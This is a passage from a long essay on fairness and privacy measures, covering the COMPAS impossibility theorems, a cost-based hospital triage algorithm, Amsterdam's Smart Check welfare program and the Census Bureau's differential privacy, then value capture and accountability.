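If y is 0.6, then x is 0.4 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.1 in a group with a base rate of 20%. The two groups can share the same x and y only if their base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, with y equal to 1 and x equal to 0.

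Perfect prediction is a stricter exception than never flagging anyone wrongly. Suppose a program flags no one wrongly but misses 30% of reoffenders in each group of 2,000. Chouldechova's result does not rule this out. But 23% of unflagged people in the first group will reoffend, compared with 7% in the second, so no single score for unflagged people can be calibrated in both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. Their theorem applies to scores from any source, so experienced judges estimating risk by instinct would face the same conflict.

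More recent work extends these results. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives an equation linking the two kinds of unfairness to the program's inaccuracy and the difference between the groups. The theorem is a special case of this equation. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) considers every finite checklist of fairness criteria, and cites a finding that any two of calibration, equal error rates and equal flagging rates conflict. For example, if the base rates differ, only a useless program can have both equal error rates and equal flagging rates, because it would have to flag reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often.

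### A choice that ordinary talk hid

People who defend formal definitions can count this theorem as a success. Before 2016, a county could promise that its risk assessments would be unbiased, and few people would have asked which kind of bias it meant. The theorem is a strong example of Abebe and colleagues' claim that formal work can expose hidden choices. It also means that a vendor can't generally promise to satisfy all the conflicting definitions at once.

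Once the choice is explicit, people can ask what it depends on. One factor is what happens to the people the program flags. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get a longer penalty. Among defendants who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between black and white defendants is then the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag adds six months in jail, the gap of 21 percentage points in Broward County leads to an average difference of about 39 days.

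But some agencies use risk scores to decide whom to help. If a flag led to a place in a drug treatment programme, the people with most reason to complain might be the reoffenders who weren't flagged. In ProPublica's figures, COMPAS failed to flag 48% of white reoffenders and 28% of black ones, so the same results would then support a complaint that it was unfair to white defendants.

It is less clear that either measure defines fairness. Suppose half the defendants in one town have a 60% risk of reoffending and the other half have a 10% risk, while in another town one in ten has a 60% risk and the rest have a 10% risk. A program flags everyone at 60% without knowing where anyone lives. Its false positive rate is 31% in the first town and 5% in the second, although it treats any two people with the same risk identically. Northpointe made much the same argument about COMPAS, attributing its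 unequal error rates to differences in the groups' score distributions.

Calibration can mislead too. A program that ignored individual differences could give everyone in the first town a score of 35% and everyone in the second 15%. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated, because those are the towns' average risks. But a man with a 10% risk would get a score more than twice as high in the first town as in the second, just because of his neighbours.

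Both measures are therefore better understood as warning signs than as definitions. An unequal false positive rate is a reason to look more closely at a program, just as a high temperature is a reason to examine a patient. On this view, the theorems show that at least one warning sign will nearly always be present, which is a weaker claim than saying fairness is impossible.

### What mathematics can't settle

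The theorems don't show which measure a court should prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues say they make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Jacobs and Wallach argue that the two sides disagreed about what fairness is, not about how to measure a shared idea of it. Predictive parity expresses the idea that a score should mean the same for everyone, while error-rate balance expresses the idea that no group should suffer more from mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", a term the philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced in 1956 for concepts such as art and democracy. Competent people keep disagreeing about the proper use of such a concept, and they have real arguments, but none that everyone has to accept.

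Even if fairness is a contested concept, some uses of the word are indefensible. Both sides in the COMPAS dispute, for example, would have condemned a program that added two points to the score of every black defendant. People can also still be persuaded to change their minds about what is fair. Calling fairness contested means only that a theorem or a dictionary couldn't end the argument.

A more exact definition may only move the disagreement elsewhere. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly. People can accept that rule and still disagree about whether a burglar with two convictions and a steady job is similar to one with a single conviction and no job. Some researchers avoid this problem by assuming that each person's quality is already known, but people also disagree about what makes a good tenant or employee.

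Jacobs and Wallach worry that putting an argument about values into mathematics hides it from the people it affects. This can be true even if the theorems brought a choice into the open, because they made it visible to people who can follow an equation. A defendant in Broward County was unlikely to hear of the choice unless somebody explained it to him in words, as ProPublica did fairly well before either theorem appeared.

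Legislatures and courts have already made part of this choice. In the United States, setting a higher threshold for flagging black defendants than for white ones would equalise the error rates, but in many cases it would break the law against treating people differently by race.

### Looking beyond the moment of decision

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that both sides asked too narrow a question because they looked only at how a program turns facts about a defendant into a score. They took for granted how the defendants came to differ and what the court would do with the score.

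Green's best argument concerns the exception that the theorems allow, a program that predicts perfectly. Such a program would meet Northpointe's and ProPublica's definitions of fairness and all three of Kleinberg and colleagues' conditions. In Broward County it would flag 51% of black defendants and 39% of white ones, and the court might jail them all. Green attributes the higher rate of crime among black Americans, beyond any bias in arrests, to past and present discrimination. If he is right, a court that relied on the perfect program would punish people for the effects of an injustice, and no measure of error would show this because the program would make no errors.

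He takes two remedies from writers on equality. Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Martha Minow trace the problem to how a society treats some groups as inferior, so the first remedy is to reduce the disparities that produce unequal base rates. Joseph Fishkin, also a legal scholar, objects to making so much depend on a few contests, so the second remedy is to lower the stakes of the decision. In college admissions, for example, a state could improve the schools that most black children attend and create more ways to live comfortably without a degree. Either change would make disputes over admission less bitter.

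Green doesn't want to put this wider kind of equality into a mathematical model, because he thinks that would bring back the narrow view. But the effects of his remedies can be calculated with the existing mathematics. Reducing disparities changes the base rate, p. If the base rate in the first of the two groups of 2,000 fell from 50% to 30%, its false positive rate would fall from 17.5% to 7.5%, much closer to the other group's 4.4%. Lowering the stakes changes the penalty in Chouldechova's calculation. If a flag meant one week in jail instead of six months, the average gap in jail time between innocent black and white defendants would shrink from 39 days to a day and a half.

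The program itself may also change base rates. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), predictive parity and error-rate balance can both hold if people adjust their behaviour to the rule that classifies them. By Chouldechova's equation, this can happen only if their responses make the base rates equal or if the program flags no one wrongly. Such a rule exists in a theoretical model, but real defendants may not respond in the required way, particularly since few of them know how COMPAS works.

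The remedies are slow, though, and a judge deciding a defendant's case this afternoon can't wait for better schools. Green could answer that the judge should jail far fewer people whatever their scores, which doesn't require changing the base rates. That answer works less well for a hospital with one kidney to allocate, because nobody can lower the stakes for the patient who doesn't get it.

Some differences in base rates also have little to do with oppression. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with high COMPAS scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. The same score therefore overstates women's risk of reoffending relative to men's. Northpointe sells a separate test for women, which Broward County didn't use. Using it would give a man and a woman with the same record different scores, and somebody would have to decide whether that was fair. Few people would want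 to wait to decide until men committed as few crimes as women.

### Which theories the measures express

If the measures express different theories of fairness, we should be able to match each measure to a theory. Hoda Heidari and colleagues tried to do this in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018), using economists' models of equality of opportunity. These models separate a person's circumstances, such as her parents' income, from her effort, such as the hours she studied, and allow only effort to justify unequal results.

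Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, build on a more general version called Fair Equality of Chances. It replaces effort with any "morally decisive" factor, which could be need, merit or a right, and circumstances with "morally arbitrary" factors. In symbols, the condition is

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d).

Here b is a harm or benefit, d is the decisive factor, s and s′ are any two values of the arbitrary factor, and F is the distribution of b. In other words, the arbitrary factor must not affect the chances of the harm or benefit among people who are alike in the decisive factor.

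With race as the arbitrary factor, different choices for the other two parts produce the rival measures:

| Measure | Harm | What may justify a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal flagging rates | Getting a flag | Nothing |
| Error-rate balance | Getting a flag | Whether the person reoffends |
| Predictive parity | Getting a flag that proves wrong | Whether the program flagged the person |

The measures are easier to argue about when set out like this. Someone who favours error-rate balance has to defend judging a decision by what a defendant does later, which the judge couldn't have known. Supporters of predictive parity have to explain why the program's own output should count as a reason for treating people differently. They can fairly answer that the flag summarises the evidence about those people, but the program that relies on two town averages shows that the summary may be poor.

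Truong and colleagues apply the same three parts to systems that generate text and images. COMPAS produces one number with a fairly clear consequence, whereas a chatbot gives open-ended answers to many kinds of requests. An evaluator therefore has to specify the harm (such as an insulting stereotype or a less useful answer), which features of the user should not affect the output, and which may.

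Their examples show how hard the last two are to separate. They list writing style among the features that might be arbitrary, and literacy among those that might justify a difference. Suppose a man asks about his tenancy in badly spelt English and gets a shorter, simpler reply than a lawyer would. The chatbot could be described as penalising his style or as sensibly adapting to his reading level. Truong and colleagues say that their framework doesn't resolve such disagreements and is meant to make the assumptions clear enough to discuss.

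Many theories of fairness still have no accepted formal version. Jacobs and Wallach cite four accounts of equal opportunity described by the philosopher Richard Arneson, and think that measures comparing groups could capture one or two of them at most. These measures are limited by their inputs. Chouldechova points out that all the measures she discusses constrain the same small table, which counts each group's right and wrong flags. Two counties could have identical tables even if base rates differ in one because it kept black families out of good schools and jobs for decades, and in the other because one group is much younger. Every measure calculated from the table gives the same result in both counties, so none of them can express a theory on which past injustice matters.

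Theories about relations between people are in a similar position, apart from Fish and Stark's model of one blatant failure of equal standing. So are theories of fair procedure, which require that a defendant be able to see and answer the evidence against him. Parts of these theories could be formalised fairly easily. A court could record whether each defendant had a hearing and how long it lasted. A program could then check that the figures were the same for both races, but the record would not show whether the judge had listened.

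## Whether using a model serves the value or changes it

A court that starts recording how long each hearing lasts will probably get longer hearings. A judge who wants good figures can prolong a hearing by reading another file, and after some years new judges may learn that a fair hearing is one that lasts twenty minutes. The record could be accurate throughout and still do damage because of how people responded to it, so checking it before the court adopted it would not have been enough. Makers of formal models for American hospitals, the city of Amsterdam and the US census all had evidence in favour of their models before anyone relied on them, but the results were very different in each case.

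### Cost in place of need

Many American health systems give extra help, such as more contact with nurses, to patients with complex illnesses. They want to give the few places available to the patients with the greatest need. Commercial software affecting millions of patients ranked people by how much their health care was likely to cost. Cost is a convenient proxy for need because insurers record every bill and sick people's care usually costs more.

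Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined how the program worked at a large hospital. It predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients, but at any given score, black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. Because access to care was unequal, the health system spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can't get time off work to go. The first will cost more, so a perfect forecast of cost will rank him higher.

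Of the patients whose scores qualified them for the programme automatically, 17.7% were black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that this share would rise to 46.5% if the hospital replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it, until the black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. Doctors could also consider patients with somewhat lower scores, but their choices corrected only a small part of the gap.

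The researchers then changed the proxy by training a program to predict the number of active chronic conditions instead of total cost. This raised the share of black patients in the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. They also worked with the original program's maker on a national set of about 3.7 million patients. In the original version, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A version that combined predictions of cost and health cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

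This is good evidence that the proxy caused most of the problem, but the 84% partly reflects how the researchers measured success. They added a prediction of health to the score and then judged the score by a measure of health, so it was bound to improve. They also didn't follow patients to see whether the new ranking improved their health. A count of chronic conditions misses illness in patients who never see a doctor, because they have no diagnoses on record. It also measures sickness, and the sickest patient isn't always the one whom extra nurse visits would help most.

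### A fraud check designed to be fair

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of failure. Its Smart Check program was meant to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to prevent fraud while protecting applicants' rights, and it measured fairness by comparing how often the program wrongly flagged people from different groups. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide among the preparations.

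MIT Technology Review investigated the project in 2025 with the newspaper *Trouw* and Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists. The city gave them several versions of the program, along with data on how it had judged real applicants. Its developers had kept nationality and gender out of the inputs, but an early version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. This can happen because other facts, such as how many addresses someone has had, may be related to nationality.

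The developers responded by reweighting the past cases from which the program learned. Suppose the records contain 100 investigations of migrants, 60 of which found a problem, and 100 of other people, 40 of which did. In a common form of reweighting, developers count each of the 60 migrant cases that found a problem as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25, so that both kinds add up to about 50. They swap the two weights for everyone else, and the program no longer learns that migrants are more likely to have broken the rules.

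After the gap shrank in tests, the city tried the program on live applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the reporting also mentions the bias against women. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective, despite the vast amount of time and money invested in it. The city dropped the program, and the Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as its end date.

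A few explanations are possible. Reweighting by nationality does not guarantee equal treatment of women. The new applicants may have differed from the people staff had chosen to investigate in earlier years. Chance may also have contributed, because the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications. If a program wrongly flags 10% of honest men and 10% of honest women in the long run, a pilot with 800 of each will show a gap of more than 3 percentage points about one time in twenty. For a smaller group, such as people of one nationality, the gap could easily be twice as large.

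Amsterdam's Participation Council, which speaks for benefit recipients, objected to the project itself as well as its error rates. Rates of wrongful suspicion can be equal across groups and still be high, since a program that flagged every applicant would treat all groups alike. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* uses Smart Check to introduce a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions. In the study, a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly. People who don't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients trust such systems, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A city that consulted its residents in general could therefore misjudge what its welfare applicants would accept.

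The measure of fairness served fairness even though Smart Check didn't, because the measure gave the city a reason to revise the program and then to stop using it. If the city had promised only to be "responsible", its officials would have found it much easier to keep using the program.

### Privacy as a limit on what one record can reveal

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed statistics without revealing anyone's answers. For the 2020 census it adopted a version of differential privacy, a definition that Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists proposed in 2006. Let D be a set of records and D′ the same set with one person's record changed. Let M be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn records into published statistics, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

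P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S].

Changing one person's answers can't change the probability of any published result by more than a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. For example, a woman might report that she is disabled, while a snoop who knows everybody else's answers thinks hers is equally likely to be yes or no.

| | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest permitted factor, e^ε | 1.11 | 2.72 |
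| Possible probability of a result that would have a 10% chance if she had answered differently | 9.0% to 11.1% | 3.7% to 27.2% |
| How sure the snoop can become that she is disabled, starting from 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| Average error in one count, using a standard form of noise | 10 people | 1 person |

The last row shows the error that the protection adds. An error of 10 people hardly matters in a city, but it matters a lot in a census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes figures. The median populated block in 2010 had 23 residents.

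Each additional statistic also weakens the protection. If the Bureau published ten counts with ε = 0.1 each, the limit for all of them together would be ε = 1. *Census TopDown* (2022) compares ε to a budget that an agency can divide among tables and levels of geography. The definition also protects individuals better than households. If five people in a household change their answers, the permitted factor at ε = 1 is e^5, or about 148.

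Differential privacy covers only part of what people mean by privacy. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, explain this restriction using a 1950s study that linked smoking to lung cancer. Because of that research, an insurer can charge a young smoker more today. The higher charge harms him, but the study can't have revealed his record, because he wasn't born when it took place. A definition of privacy that ruled out such inferences would also prevent researchers from publishing the finding that smoking causes cancer.

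This is a sensible limit for a statistical agency, though someone might still feel that a company had invaded her privacy by guessing her religion from her name and street. *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021) reports that people's race remained predictable from data protected in this way. This didn't necessarily violate differential privacy, but it is relevant to whether the method's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

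### How the Bureau tested its methods

In the three previous censuses, the Bureau had protected people's privacy mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of similar households nearby. To test this protection, its researchers reconstructed individual records from a small part of the tables published from the 2010 census. Of these records, 91.8% matched the confidential ones on block, sex, age (exact or within a few years), race and ethnicity. The researchers then linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases and correctly identified 24.8% of the people in the test.

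Critics, including the demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, objected that chance could produce many of the matches in earlier results. In a block where nearly everyone is white, guessing that a resident is white will usually be right. Abowd and Hawes report a test that deals with much of this objection. They looked at people who were the only ones of their age and sex in their block, and whose race was not the block's most common one. Guessing the most common race would always be wrong for these people. The attack got race and ethnicity right for 89.2% of those it matched to a commercial record, but it matched only 13.7% of the group.

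After using differential privacy for the 2020 data on voting districts, the Bureau compared the method with a heavier form of swapping by applying both to the 2010 records. It released the results in 2022, so they can't have guided its original choice. In this comparison, the Bureau assumed a worst-case attack in which the attacker could use the confidential census file itself to find names.

| | Swapping as in 2010 | Heavier swapping | Differential privacy |
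|---|---|---|---|
| People correctly identified | 75.5% | 46.6% | 27.4% |
| Average error in a county's count of people aged 18 to 64 | Confidential | 494 people | 13 people |

The new method did better on both measures. Abowd and Hawes both worked for the Bureau, and its staff chose the amount of swapping used in the comparison, so the result doesn't rule out that another form of swapping would have done well. But a difference of 494 to 13 is hard to attribute to small design choices.

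The theorem supports the Bureau's case less than these experiments do. The Bureau used a looser version of the definition than the formula above, and it set ε at 17.14 for people's records in the data for drawing voting districts. The permitted factor is then about 28 million, which on its own rules out almost nothing. That factor is only an upper limit, and an actual attacker could learn far less. The Bureau also exempted some counts from its privacy accounting, such as each state's total population. Because of complications like these, *Census TopDown* called the method's overall guarantees poorly understood.

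None of this is a mistake in the definition of differential privacy, which specifies exactly what ε means but not how large it should be. Abowd and Hawes say that policy largely determined the census settings, and the Data Foundation warns that technical work can obscure a policy choice. Anyone who heard only that the census was "differentially private" would not have learned the size of ε, the choice that mattered most.

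### The dispute over small places

The Bureau's method, called TopDown, first adds random noise to many counts. It then adjusts them so that no count is negative and the figures for small areas add up to those for larger ones. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection*, did the first independent evaluation of both this method and swapping, using 2010 data. The noisy block counts were wrong by an average of 39.1 people, which the adjustments reduced to 4.9. By comparison, the Bureau estimated that missing people or counting them wrongly produced an average error of 5.5 people per block, and that other mistakes, such as putting a house in the wrong place, produced an average error of 1.5.

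The adjustments also introduce errors. Suppose a block has one resident and the noise is equally likely to add or subtract 3, making the count 4 or −2. Raising −2 to 0 makes the average published count 2, twice the true population. The counts for larger blocks then have to be lowered to keep the totals correct. Kenny and colleagues found that the method overcounted small blocks by about two or three people on average and undercounted large ones.

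The 2021 paper on redistricting had found a more worrying pattern in a trial version, where the noise moved people in the recorded counts from racially mixed areas to more uniform ones. The Bureau changed its settings after criticism from users. In the later evaluation, some kinds of area where 30% to 70% of residents were not white still lost people in the counts, but only about one to three per area on average.

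Swapping had left every block's total population exactly right, so the new method was clearly worse on that measure. For counts of racial groups, the two methods had errors of similar size. A typical error for a racial group in a block was about three people, which could be more than the group's size. Both sides in the dispute had a point. The new method did little harm to county and city figures, but nobody should have relied on a count of Hispanic residents in one small block, which was also true in 2010, though fewer people knew it then.

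Some critics objected to the noise on principle. Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, wrote that the government had replaced real communities with "statistical fiction" (quoted in Beecher Local's *Census Bureau plans 2030 count as 2020 lawsuit continues*, 2026). On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding random noise to any Census Bureau statistical product. The order makes accurate and objective information a primary goal. The Bureau must now protect people mainly by coarsening its statistics, for example by rounding them or grouping ages into ranges, and may withhold them as a last resort.

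According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't return to the method it used in 2010. The published 2020 results won't change. The Bureau plans to release a trial product for public comment in mid-2027, before it settles the design for 2030.

The Bureau used an older method, withholding figures, until it gave that up for the 1990 census. Abowd and Hawes say it did so because users disliked the missing details and the method didn't protect people well enough. Suppose a table shows that a village has 40 residents, with 25 in one group and 13 in another, and withholds the count for the third group to protect its members. Anyone can work out that the third group has 2. To prevent this, the Bureau would have to withhold other figures too, including some that are harmless by themselves.

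Small communities may therefore lose more from the ban than they lost from the noise. In Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), John Abowd, the Bureau's chief scientist when it adopted differential privacy, predicts that most people who draw voting districts would find the coarser data unusable. A Commerce Department spokesperson replied that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics. In August, Bureau officials conceded that they would have to stop publishing some data sets, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The Bureau later released the 2025 results of its main annual survey about six weeks late, as Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reports.

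The department was willing to publish less to avoid adding errors on purpose. That is a judgement about how to weigh several values, so the ban doesn't show that differential privacy was a bad model of privacy. But the episode does count against the method in practice, because it can't keep protecting privacy if the people who rely on the statistics come to see it as a fraud. The Bureau explained it more successfully to computer scientists than to the public.

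### Adopting the measure as a goal

In all three cases people could still say what they cared about and compare the model with it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen examines what happens when they stop doing so. In *Value Capture* (2024), he describes people with rich and subtle values who enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and begin to reason from that version instead. For example, someone who buys a fitness tracker to be healthy might soon be staying up late to reach 10,000 steps when she would be better off asleep.

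Value capture differs from cheating. A teacher who drills her class for a test she thinks is silly, because her job depends on the scores, still has her old idea of good teaching. She would be sorry if the scores rose while the children stopped reading for pleasure. A teacher whose values the test has captured wouldn't mind, because raising scores is now what she means by teaching well. The second case is harder to correct, because removing the reward would be enough to change what the first teacher does, but the second would still want to raise scores.

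Nguyen thinks institutional metrics are useful partly because they simplify. A school inspector, a minister and a parent can all use the same score because it leaves out whatever only someone in the classroom would understand. A person who adopts the score as her own goal therefore gets a value suited to the institution's need to compare many people rather than to her own life. She also lets the institution decide exactly what she cares about.

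A change of this kind can also be an improvement. A surgeon who begins recording her patients' pain may realise that she had been neglecting it, and she may be right to care about it more. Dewey would say that she had appraised her aims and improved them. Whether the change is an improvement seems to depend on whether she can still recognise when the number is wrong. If she has learned from the measure, she will worry when a patient reports little pain because he is too sedated to speak, rather than being pleased with the low score, as she would be if the measure had captured her values.

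The published evidence on the hospital program doesn't show whether its users had come to think of need as cost. They may have trusted a label such as "risk score" without asking what the score predicted. To show capture, researchers would need to compare how people judged cases before and after they began using a score, including cases where the score was plainly wrong.

### Reorganising work so that a computer can follow it

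A model can change a practice even if nobody's values change. Philip Agre, a computer scientist who turned to social theory, explained how in *Surveillance and Capture* (1994). He objected to the idea that a computer system just records an activity that would have gone on anyway. He described a cycle with five stages, which a company that sends carers to old people's homes could go through like this:

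- Analysis: a consultant divides a visit into basic actions, such as washing, dressing, feeding and giving medicine.
- Articulation: she works out the ways in which these actions can follow one another. Agre called the result a "grammar of action".
- Imposition: the company requires carers to organise their visits in this way.
- Instrumentation: carers enter each action on a phone as they complete it.
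- Elaboration: managers use the records to compare carers, and cut visits from 40 minutes to 25.

Talking to a lonely man about his late wife isn't on the list. A carer may value it as much as ever, but she now has to do it in her own time or while she washes him. Nguyen's account wouldn't cover her, because she hasn't adopted the company's measure as her goal. But the visits have changed, and a carer trained under the new system may never learn that they used to include conversation.

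This also makes fit harder to check. Before the system was introduced, an observer might have found that the list covered 70% of what carers did. After a year she might find that it covered 98%, because the carers had stopped doing most of what it left out. The model would appear more accurate because it had changed the practice it described. An evaluator therefore needs a description of the practice from before the system was introduced, or from a place that never adopted it.

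The US Census Bureau may soon change a definition to suit the records. In 2020 it counted people at their usual residence, the place where they live and sleep most of the time. Draft documents in Talking Points Memo's *The Census Bureau’s Eyebrow-Raising Justification for Sweeping 2030 Changes* would require that place to be consistent with people's tax records. A student who sleeps in one city but files her taxes from her parents' house in another would then be counted at her parents' house. The new definition might be easier to check against records, but a town that used the results to plan its buses would have a less accurate picture of who lived there.

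### Holding institutions to account

A defender of metrics can reply that practices without them are often unaccountable. If hospitals say that they choose patients for extra help by experience and judgement, outsiders have little evidence for challenging the choices. Because the hospital they studied had a score for every patient and records of their health, Obermeyer and colleagues could show that black patients were losing out. The journalists in Amsterdam could likewise compare one version of Smart Check with another, but they would have had no such record of how a caseworker's suspicions had changed.

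Voters use census figures in the same way. Those who claim that a map of voting districts discriminates against them need to know how many people of each race live where. Under the Bureau's draft rule, the 2030 census would no longer collect data on race and ethnicity. Meeta Anand, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, told Talking Points Memo that people who can't point to evidence of discrimination lose the ability to make a claim.

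The Bureau defends the rule partly by pointing out that governments have used such data against minorities, as in the internment of Japanese Americans. Critics doubt that this is its actual reason, but the danger is real. A table that helps a minority prove discrimination can also help a hostile official find its members. Differential privacy was meant to preserve the first use while making it harder to identify individuals, but it does not hide a neighbourhood where most people belong to one group.

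In another paper, *Transparency Is Surveillance*, Nguyen agrees that public measures can expose bias and corruption, but he argues that they also push experts towards actions that outsiders can understand. A social worker may have a good reason to visit one family five times and another only once. If her office publishes the number of visits per family, she may even out her visits to avoid having to explain the difference at length.

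An institution can reduce this problem by using a measure to find cases for closer inspection rather than to reward or punish anyone directly. The social worker's manager, for example, could ask about the five visits. But even a measure meant only to flag cases creates an incentive to distort it if someone suffers when a case is flagged. An official whose project will end if the gap between men and women exceeds 3 points has a reason to choose a favourable month for the test. It helps if someone else collects the figures and if the people being judged have a say in what to measure.

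### Bad models and bad uses

A natural test of a harmful deployment is whether the harm would remain if everybody used the model exactly as intended. The harm from the function for predicting hurt disappears when only the hospital uses it and the blackmailer doesn't. But the health program would still have ranked sicker black patients behind healthier white ones, even if every doctor had followed its ranking perfectly.

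The answer also depends on which value the model is supposed to represent. The health program forecast next year's bills fairly well, and an insurer could reasonably have used it to plan a budget. The hospital mistakenly treated this model of cost as a model of need. Whether we call it a bad model of need or a good model of cost badly used matters less than whether someone states the intended value in advance, as Fish and Stark recommend. Otherwise the maker can blame the user for relying on the program, and the user can blame the maker.

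To find the fault in a system like Smart Check, a city would need to record what the program recommended, what staff did and what each investigation found. Suppose 1,000 honest men and 1,000 honest women apply. If the program flags 100 of each but staff investigate 50 of the flagged men and 90 of the flagged women, the staff have introduced the difference. If the program flags 60 men and 120 women and staff investigate them all, the difference came from the program. The city could get stronger evidence by hiding the program's advice from some caseworkers, chosen at random, and checking whether the others decided differently.

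Neither method is enough if the model was good at first and people then adapted to it. If a health program began ranking patients by their number of diagnoses, hospitals that wanted more places would have a reason to record more diagnoses. Scores would rise without anybody being sicker. Evaluators could detect this with a measure that nobody gains from changing, such as blood tests on a random sample of patients each year. If diagnoses rose and the blood test results stayed the same, using the number of diagnoses to rank patients would probably have made it a worse measure of how sick they were.

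### Comparing a model with the people it replaces

It would be unfair to reject a model for making mistakes if people made more before. Critics of the census noise often compared the published figures with the true ones, but the alternative in 2020 was swapping. According to Kenny and colleagues, the Bureau doesn't seem to have published any measure of the errors that swapping introduced in 1990, 2000 or 2010. The newer method looked worse partly because its designers were open about the noise. Officials who see this may decide it is safer to keep the next method's errors secret.

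Human decisions have hidden errors as well. If caseworkers investigate only the applications they find suspicious, nobody learns how many of the others contained mistakes. A program trained on those investigations will lack the same information, and testing it on the same records won't reveal what it misses. To compare the two fairly, the city should have the staff and the program assess the same new applications independently, and should also investigate some that neither flagged.

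Such a comparison depends on how far a bias spreads and how easily it can be corrected, as well as on average accuracy. A biased caseworker affects the people who come to her desk, and they may see a kinder one next time. A program applies the same bias to everyone, which is why one choice of proxy could affect millions of patients. But a program's bias is easier to correct, because changing the program once changes every later decision, whereas retraining hundreds of caseworkers is slow and may not work.

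The existing practice may also be a poor standard, since a program can be better than careless staff and still not be worth having. Amsterdam could have compared Smart Check with choosing applications by lottery. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applications contain a serious error, and the city has time to investigate 100. A lottery will find about 10 errors and subject about 90 honest people to investigation, with no bias against anyone. A program that is right 30% of the time will find 30 errors and subject 70 honest people to investigation. If most of those 70 are women, the city has to decide whether finding 20 more errors justifies the unfairness. The lottery would also give the city a fair estimate of how common errors are, which it needs to decide how much to investigate.
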